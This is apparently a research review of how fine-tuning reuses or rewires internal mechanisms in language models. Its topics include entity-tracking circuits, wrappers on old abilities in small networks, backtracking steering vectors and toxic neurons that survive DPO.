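| Model | Accuracy, full model | With LLaMA-7B's 72 heads | With Goat-7B's 175 heads |
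|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 66% | 66% | 77% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 76% |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% | 81% |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% | 79% |

Random sets of heads scored between 0% and 2%. The old circuit recovered 89% of Goat-7B's accuracy and 88% of FLoat-7B's, a ratio the researchers call faithfulness. But the base model already had most of that accuracy. Fine-tuning added 16 percentage points, and the old circuit accounts for only 7 of them in Goat-7B and 6 in FLoat-7B. Because the test uses the fine-tuned weights, it shows that the same heads still do the task, but it doesn't show that training left them unchanged.

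The researchers conclude that fine-tuning added components to the circuit. Of the 72 heads in LLaMA-7B's circuit, 54 reappear in the same group in Goat-7B's. But Goat-7B's circuit is larger partly because the researchers started their search with 200 candidate heads, compared with only 90 for LLaMA-7B.

Many of the added heads may already have been useful before training. With Goat-7B's 175 heads and the rest averaged out, LLaMA-7B improved from 66% to 77% without any change to its weights. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of the heads they averaged out work against the correct answer. (The circuit they traced in FLoat-7B raised LLaMA-7B only to 69%, so the gain depends on the exact selection.)

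To locate the improvement, they gave LLaMA-7B and an arithmetic model the same prompt, then copied the outputs of one group of heads from the arithmetic model into LLaMA-7B. Copying the value fetchers' outputs raised LLaMA-7B to the arithmetic model's accuracy, but this is limited evidence of reuse because these heads write the answer itself. Copying the position transmitters' outputs also helped substantially, and this is better evidence because LLaMA-7B's own value fetchers had to read the copied signal. The arithmetic model must therefore have sent a better signal in a form that the old heads could use, which fits reweighting.

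FLoat-7B still got 51% of answers right with all 68 value fetchers in its own circuit removed, so other heads can partly replace them.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found similar reuse after fine-tuning models on indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Fine-tuning strengthened existing heads and recruited new ones that did the same jobs, even when training continued for longer. In Prakash and colleagues' task, the contents of the boxes never change. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) extends the analysis to objects that move. It describes a mechanism for putting an object into a box that is similar to the 2024 circuit, and a separate one for removing an object, which uses a tag to suppress the object's name everywhere.

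### A thin wrapper around an old ability

Researchers have to infer what a released model could do before fine-tuning. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* by building abilities into small networks. In some experiments they used Tracr, a program that converts an algorithm directly into a network's weights. In others they trained a network with about 3 million parameters on strings of letters from an artificial grammar.

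In their main experiment, pre-training taught the network to count how often a letter occurs, and fine-tuning then trained it to count only the letter b. The researchers varied the share of pre-training counting examples that involved counting b's from 0.1% to 30%. They also added a shortcut to some of the fine-tuning data by making the number of b's one more than the number of a's, so a network that could already count a's could get the right answer by adding one.

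When b had been rare and the shortcut was available, the network learned the shortcut. It did well on test strings where the shortcut worked and badly on the rest. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper, meaning a small change on top of an old ability. In our terms this is rewiring, because the network still represents the number of a's but later components use it differently.

They support this with two kinds of evidence. First, after fine-tuning with a low learning rate (which makes each update small), they searched for the neurons whose removal most improved counting a's. Removing 5 to 15 of these neurons restored the old ability and damaged the new one. Deleting a few neurons can hardly teach a network to count, so the old ability must have survived fine-tuning. Second, a linear probe could still read the number of a's from the hidden states.

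The researchers then trained the fine-tuned network to count a's again. The old ability returned within 100 to 1,000 updates if b had been common in pre-training, and after about 3,000 if b had been rare. By comparison, a network that had first learned to count b's needed 4,500 updates to learn to count a's. The difference is therefore fairly small when b was rare, which is where the pruning evidence for a wrapper is strongest.

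In another version, any of three tokens could prompt the network to count. In pre-training, the first token appeared with several letters and the other two only with a. After fine-tuning to count b's with the first token, the network could no longer count a's when the prompt used that token. It still counted them perfectly with either of the other tokens, provided b had been common enough in pre-training. An old behaviour can therefore disappear with one prompt format but remain with another.

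Jain and colleagues repeated some tests on language models with 91 million parameters that write children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Some models had never really stopped, so their quick recovery means little. The fairest comparison is between a model whose fine-tuning had reduced twists to 12% of stories and a control model that had never seen a twist but wrote them at the same rate. After 30 updates of training on twists, the fine-tuned model wrote them in 56% of stories and the control in 31%.

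Fine-tuning did produce real change under some conditions, mostly with a learning rate ten times higher. The probe for the number of a's became less accurate only when this rate followed pre-training in which b was rare. In the Tracr network, attention moved away from the a's only with a large learning rate and no shortcut in the data. When b had been rare in pre-training, the network learned to count it properly only if the learning rate was high enough and the shortcut failed on some training examples. Under these conditions, the old ability was insufficient for the task and the updates were large enough to build something else.

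### Tasks the starting model does badly

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) object that earlier studies chose tasks the models could already do. GPT-2, for example, gets about 98% on indirect object identification before fine-tuning. Wang, Hu and colleagues instead fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B and two larger models (2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters) on mathematical tasks such as addition, number sequences and least common multiples. Accuracy before fine-tuning ranged from 10% (sums with numbers up to 500) to 47% (sums with numbers up to 100). Full fine-tuning raised these to 64% and 97%.

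They traced circuits at several checkpoints by giving each edge a score:

score = |(e_altered − e_clean) · g|

Here e is the signal that the earlier component sends, measured on the original prompt and on an altered one, for example with a different operation. The average gradient, g, measures how strongly the output responds to that signal. The top 5% of edges form the circuit. Across checkpoints, the edges changed two to three times as much as the nodes, which stayed similar. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reorganises the connections into new circuits.

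Part of this difference comes from how change is measured. If a node normally belongs to the circuit as long as it has at least one selected edge, a head with ten selected edges could have five of them replaced and still count as unchanged. The rate also averages the changes between successive checkpoints, so an edge that drops out and comes back counts twice. Wang and colleagues measure how much the circuit varies when they alter the prompts. Comparing that variation with the change during training would show how much of the change is noise.

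A new edge in this sense need not involve a new representation either. If training makes a head write the same direction twice as strongly, the first factor in the score doubles for all of the head's outgoing edges, and some of them may enter the top 5%. If a later component instead becomes twice as sensitive to that direction, the second factor doubles, which can also move edges into the top 5%. The edge score therefore can't distinguish reweighting from rewiring, since either could look like a new circuit.

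The edge changes seem useful for deciding which layers should get larger adapters. Accuracy on sums up to 300 reached 82.7% when the five layers with the most changed edges got larger adapters, compared with 77.5% when the five layers were chosen at random.

The two papers' findings differ less than their conclusions do. Prakash and colleagues also found many additional heads after fine-tuning, and Wang and colleagues also found that most nodes remained. Prakash and colleagues' main evidence for reuse came from running the starting model's circuit alone in the fine-tuned model, a test that Wang and colleagues don't report.

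### Why prior competence might predict reuse

There is a simple reason to expect more reuse when the starting model is already good at the task. Suppose an internal signal has strength s and later layers pass it on with weight w, so that it adds w·s to the score of the right answer. A small training step of size η that raises this score changes s in proportion to w, and w in proportion to s. The contribution then grows by about

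η (w² + s²)

For an existing mechanism with w = s = 1, the growth is 2η. For a potential new one with w = s = 0.1, it is 0.02η, a hundred times slower. Training would mostly strengthen the existing mechanism, and once the answers were right, there would be little pressure to build a new one. The pressure to build a new one remains if the existing mechanism gives wrong answers on many training examples.

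Jain and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence for this argument because it varies prior competence within one task. Networks that had often counted b's in pre-training reused that ability. Those that had rarely done so either took the shortcut or learned to count b's properly, the latter when given a higher learning rate and data where the shortcut sometimes failed. But these networks are tiny. The contrast between Prakash and colleagues and Wang and colleagues is weaker evidence, since the studies also differ in their models, methods and training data, and only Wang and colleagues trained on the task they analysed. A fairer test would compare the range of Wang and colleagues' sums that Pythia gets 47% right before fine-tuning with the range it gets 10% right.

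### Larger models and reinforcement learning

A model can have the circuit for a task and still score poorly on it. Gupta and colleagues traced the attention heads that make models give up a correct answer when given a misleading hint. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, resetting eight of these heads to the outputs they had without the hint restored the correct answer in 69–92% of such cases, while resetting random sets of eight restored it in at most 8%.

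The base version of Llama-3.1-8B seldom answers correctly in chat format, so it has few correct answers to abandon. Fine-tuning it on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing hints, made it switch away from correct answers at least as often as Tulu-3's supervised model, which was trained on thousands of times as many examples. Resetting eight heads previously identified in Meta's instruction-tuned version reversed 54–73% of the new switches. Fine-tuning on so few examples seems unlikely to have created this circuit from scratch.

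Gupta and colleagues also compared Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B before and after their final training stage, reinforcement learning, which made hints more effective. They ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in the six layers just below the first circuit heads that attend to the hinted answer. This moved the effect of a hint 61–73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. In Tulu, some random sets of layers worked equally well, apparently because they included a layer with an important head from the circuit. Random sets that avoided the circuit moved the effect less than 30% of the way. At 70 billion parameters, reinforcement learning didn't change the effect of hints, but that update was 45 times smaller than the one at 8 billion.

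*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on science questions, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The new circuit contained 52% of the heads in the starting model's circuit after supervised fine-tuning and 68% after reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning preserves more of the old computation.

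These circuits include about half of the model's heads, so they would overlap a great deal by chance. Random sets of the same sizes would contain 46% and 51% of the old heads, so the supervised result is barely above chance, while the reinforcement-learning result is clearly above it. The order of training is also puzzling, because reinforcement learning started from the supervised model and would have had to bring back heads that the first stage had dropped. An unstable circuit search could produce the same pattern, and repeating the search on one model would show how unstable it is.

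### Two kinds of task in one tool call

Deciding to call a tool resembles entity tracking when the model already calls tools sometimes. Reinforcement learning raised the call rate of Qian and colleagues' 3B model from 65% to 88% on prompts where a tool was appropriate, a gain similar to that of the arithmetic models over LLaMA-7B. If prior competence predicts reuse, the tool-trained model should still use most of the heads that produced its calls before training, perhaps with additional heads that perform the same functions.

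Learning an unfamiliar call format may be more like the mathematics tasks that Wang and colleagues studied. A model that has never seen a particular marker or notation for arguments will rarely write a correct call, however well it recognises that a request needs a tool. A single fine-tuning run could reuse the old circuit for deciding whether to call a tool and build new connections for the format. A researcher should trace the decision at the token where a call would open, and trace the format separately in the tokens that follow. It would also help to test the model before fine-tuning with a few examples of the format in its prompt. If it writes correct calls, it already had most of what it needed to use the format.

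Tool training can also contain a shortcut like the one in Jain and colleagues' data. If every training prompt that lists tools leads to a call, a model can learn to call whenever it sees a list. This may be why Qian and colleagues' model called tools almost indiscriminately after its shorter supervised fine-tuning. If that behaviour is a wrapper, a probe should still detect whether a tool fits. Brief training on prompts that need a text answer should also restore the model's selectivity faster than the same training would teach it to a model that never had it.

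To measure how much the tool-trained model reuses the old circuit to decide when to call the tool, one could run it with only the heads that produce the starting model's occasional calls, then count how many of the correct calls it gained from training remain. A ratio based on all calls would also count calls the model already made before training as evidence of reuse.

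## Backtracking and toxicity: old directions with changed effects

Fine-tuning can leave a direction in place and change what the model does with it. For example, one model learned to backtrack while reasoning, apparently by responding to a direction that its base model had but didn't act on. Another model learned to avoid toxic language while keeping almost all the weights that had produced it.

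### A backtracking direction from a model that doesn't backtrack

Reasoning models often abandon one line of thought and try another, typically marking the switch with a word such as "Wait". *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes directions that increase or reduce this backtracking in DeepSeek's distilled models. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the origin of such a direction by comparing the base model Llama-3.1-8B with its distilled version, a pair that Tsatsos also studied.

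The distilled model wrote answers to 300 prompts, and GPT-4o labelled the sentences that backtrack. Ward and colleagues then ran both models on these texts and computed a vector for each:

v = average state shortly before backtracking − average state over all examples

They took the states at layer 10 of 32, from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began. This window usually covers the start of the previous sentence, and vectors computed from it steered more strongly than vectors computed from the backtracking words themselves. The base model only has to read the text, so the method can compute a vector from its states even though it never backtracks in its own answers.

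Adding the base model's vector to the distilled model's hidden states produced about as many backtracking words ("wait" and "hmm") as adding the distilled model's own vector. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed an existing representation, perhaps of a more abstract concept that the two models use differently.

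The controls make a trivial explanation less likely. The researchers also steered with the average hidden state, random noise, an amplified copy of the current state, and vectors for two other kinds of sentence (deductions and descriptions of the problem). These all had less effect, although noise also made "Wait" more common. The base model's vector doesn't point towards the output weights for "wait" or "but", so it doesn't simply raise the scores of those words. However, counting words is a rough measure of backtracking. GPT-4o classified 63% of the sentences flagged by the word count as backtracking in unsteered text, but only 48% at the strongest setting tested.

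The backtracking vectors of the base and distilled models have a cosine of 0.74, which is an angle of 42°. Much of that angle may be ordinary drift, because Tsatsos's harm direction turned by 35° between the same two models and his control directions moved about as far. But 45% of the distilled vector's squared length comes from the part perpendicular to the base vector. Even if backtracking depended only on the distilled vector, a base vector of the same length would push the state 74% as far in that direction. Steering with only the perpendicular part would show whether training had added something that the base vector lacks.

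The evidence that the base model represents backtracking is also limited. When Ward and colleagues used the vector as a probe, its projection was positive on much of the text and did not follow backtracking closely. Their evidence is therefore a difference in averages and the cosine. Sentences before "Wait" may well be worded more doubtfully, and any language model could encode that difference in wording.

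The vector's failure to make the base model backtrack could have a simple cause too, since "Wait" may be unlikely in the kind of answer the base model writes. To test this, one could start the base model partway through a reasoning text and measure how much the vector raises the probability of "Wait".

### Confidence as a possible older concept

The more abstract concept could be confidence. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models to rate their confidence from 0 to 9 each time they proposed an answer. The researchers calculated a confidence direction by subtracting the average state at low ratings from the average at high ratings, and a commitment direction by subtracting the states at earlier proposals from those at final ones.

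The table gives the difference between steering up and steering down, for the probability that the next word begins backtracking and for the confidence rating.

| Model | Backtracking: confidence direction | Backtracking: commitment direction | Rating: confidence direction | Rating: commitment direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.59 | 0.56 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.65 | 0.64 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
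| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.74 | 0.81 | 6.1 | 0.6 |

Both directions control backtracking about equally well, but only the confidence direction has much effect on the rating. Their average cosine similarity was 0.028 in the layers around the best steering layer, so two nearly perpendicular directions can control the same behaviour. As Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, a direction that steers backtracking may not be the one the model normally uses. They also didn't test a base model, so we can't tell whether the confidence direction existed before reasoning training.

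In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a related direction in Qwen3-8B. They computed it from games in which the model guesses a hidden rule, by comparing the model's states before and after an answer satisfies the rule. On mathematics problems, the projection onto this direction dropped just before the model backtracked, and steering it down caused more backtracking.

They then trained 50 copies to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit". The preferred word had the highest projection among the options in 21% of trials before training and 36% afterwards. When some of these copies had to use their preferred word in the names in a program, they wrote fewer comments, as the original model does when steered upwards. The direction seems to have kept its effect while training changed what activates it, which fits reweighting. Like Cheng and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues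 leave open whether the direction comes from pre-training. They cite a 2026 study by Han, Chalmers and Izmailov reporting that reinforcement learning recruits a similar direction.

### Steering a base model towards reasoning

Ward and colleagues tested only two vectors in the base model, and others might have worked. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) searched for vectors that make a base model reason. They first trained a sparse autoencoder with only 5 to 15 features on a reasoning model's hidden states, averaged over each sentence. Each feature corresponds to a kind of reasoning step, such as checking a result. For each kind, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards the reasoning model's next token where the two models disagree.

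A hybrid model then combines the two. The base model writes the answer, and the reasoning model runs alongside it. Wherever they would choose different tokens, the reasoning model's hidden state determines the kind of step, and the program adds the matching vector to the base model's state. A small network sets the strength. The researchers measured

recovery = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning accuracy − base accuracy)

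Recovery averaged 76% on three sets of mathematics problems across four models trained only by reinforcement learning. The paper gives 11% for distilled models, but that figure seems to include QwQ-32B, which was trained by both distillation and reinforcement learning. The four purely distilled models average about 8%. The table shows three reasoning models with the same base model, followed by Ward and colleagues' pair.

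| Base model | Training of the reasoning model | GSM8K | MATH500 | Hendrycks-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Supervised, then reinforcement learning (QwQ-32B) | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps that its base model can already produce, while distillation adds new ones. Controls on two of the models trained by reinforcement learning support the claim about reinforcement learning. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two of the problem sets, compared with 20–28% when the kinds of step were chosen at random. With random vectors of the same length, the hybrid did worse than the base model.

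Part of the gap may come from the form of the answers rather than the reasoning. On GSM8K, the 32B base model scored 69%, below the 14B base model's 77%, which suggests that it lost points for how it presented its answers. A vector that corrected only the form would still count as recovering part of the gap. The vectors also come from an optimisation, so they show that the base model's later layers *can* respond usefully to these directions, but not that the base model ever activates them by itself.

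The second half of the conclusion is less certain. As Venhoff and colleagues say, low recovery could mean their search failed to find good vectors. Recovery also rose with the size of the base model, so the difference between the two kinds of training may be partly one of degree.

The two papers seem to disagree about Llama-3.1-8B. One finds an old representation in the distilled model, while the other concludes that distillation installs new mechanisms. Both can be right if the base model already has the direction and distillation gives later layers a new response to it. The base model's failure to backtrack is also more convincing because even vectors optimised to affect that model produced near-zero recovery.

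### Toxic vectors that stay in the weights

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, before and after training it to avoid toxic text. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the other and penalising large changes from the starting model.

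A feed-forward block adds a sum of fixed vectors to the hidden state x:

output = Σ m_i v_i, with m_i = σ(k_i·x)

Each neuron i has a vector k_i, which determines how active the neuron is, and a vector v_i, which the neuron adds to the hidden state. The activation function σ gives most inactive neurons a slightly negative activation instead of zero. The researchers trained a linear probe on the last layer to detect toxic comments, then selected the 128 neurons whose v_i were closest to the probe's direction. Many of these vectors promote insults and swear words. Subtracting one of them from the hidden state lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, while DPO lowered it to 0.208.

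DPO hardly changed the weights. Each weight vector, including those of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 before and after training, yet the toxic neurons became less active. Lee and colleagues traced this to tiny changes in many earlier neurons, which together shift the hidden state out of the region where the toxic neurons are active. Because the toxic neurons were still there, a small change to the weights brought the toxicity score back to 0.458 without retraining.

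*MetaSteer* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the mathematics of DPO. For a given pair of candidate next tokens, the gradient with respect to the final hidden state always points along the difference between the tokens' output weights. As a local approximation, DPO therefore adds a fixed direction to that state. The derivation doesn't show how closely a fully trained model follows this approximation.

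*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which Lee co-authored, is the main correction to the 2024 account. It repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. The researchers set the toxic neurons in each starting model to their average activity after DPO and changed nothing else. If lower activity in these neurons explained the drop in toxicity, this should have reproduced most of it. Adjusting the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced 24% of the drop in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2% in Gemma-2-2B.

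The rest came from small changes spread over all the feed-forward neurons. The changes in slightly more than half of them reduced the projection on the toxicity direction, while the changes in the others increased it. Some of the reduction came from neurons whose output points away from toxicity and which became more active. When Yang and colleagues copied only the changes that reduced the projection, GPT-2's toxicity score fell to 0.139, below the 0.210 that DPO achieved. But this set contains about half of the neurons and leaves out those whose changes increased the projection, so the result shows that the effect is widely spread but explains little about how it works.

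Both studies take the toxicity direction from the last layer, where the probe points mainly towards swear words. A lower projection there partly just means that swear words became less probable. The correction still leaves the old vectors in place, since the cosine similarity between the v_i before and after DPO was 0.99 in all four models.

In the terms used here, this is mostly reweighting. The toxic vectors promote the same words as before, and training made the model activate them less. At an earlier layer, before the offset has built up, the same change would look like rewiring.

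### When reading and steering disagree about novelty

A probe and a steering test can give different answers about whether a representation is new. A probe on the starting model tests whether the direction already varies with the behaviour, and steering tests whether the later layers already respond to it. There are four possible combinations:

| Varies with the behaviour in the starting model | Steering works in the starting model | Interpretation |
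|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Reweighting can explain the change |
| Yes | No | Rewiring: training made later layers use an old signal |
| No | Yes | Training activates a direction that later layers could already use |
| No | No | New representation |

Toxicity in GPT-2 belongs in the first row. Backtracking in the distilled Llama fits the second row best, although that placement depends on rather weak evidence from the base model's hidden states. The backtracking direction is old if judged by those states alone, but it looks new if judged by steering the base model. It is more accurate to call the direction old and its effect on the output new, much like the wrappers Jain and colleagues found in small networks.

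Probing is also the easier test to pass. A hidden state contains so much information about the text that a probe can find a signal for almost any behaviour that depends on the prompt. A base model may encode which tool a request needs without being able to call it. If a readable signal were enough to count a representation as old, fine-tuning would hardly ever count as creating a new one. Steering is a stricter test, but it can fail simply because the prompt makes the behaviour implausible.

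A starting model that already calls a tool occasionally is easier to classify than Llama-3.1-8B, which never backtracked. We can check whether the direction varies with the model's own calls rather than with text written by another model. We can also steer the model along the direction on requests where a call is plausible. If that failed to produce calls, it would be stronger evidence that the direction doesn't cause them in the starting model.

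The disagreement matters in practice because a direction that controls a behaviour can be a poor detector of it. In Cheng and colleagues' distilled model, steering with the confidence direction strongly changed backtracking, but the projection onto that direction did not correlate with whether the model settled on its answer. In the other two models, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.64.
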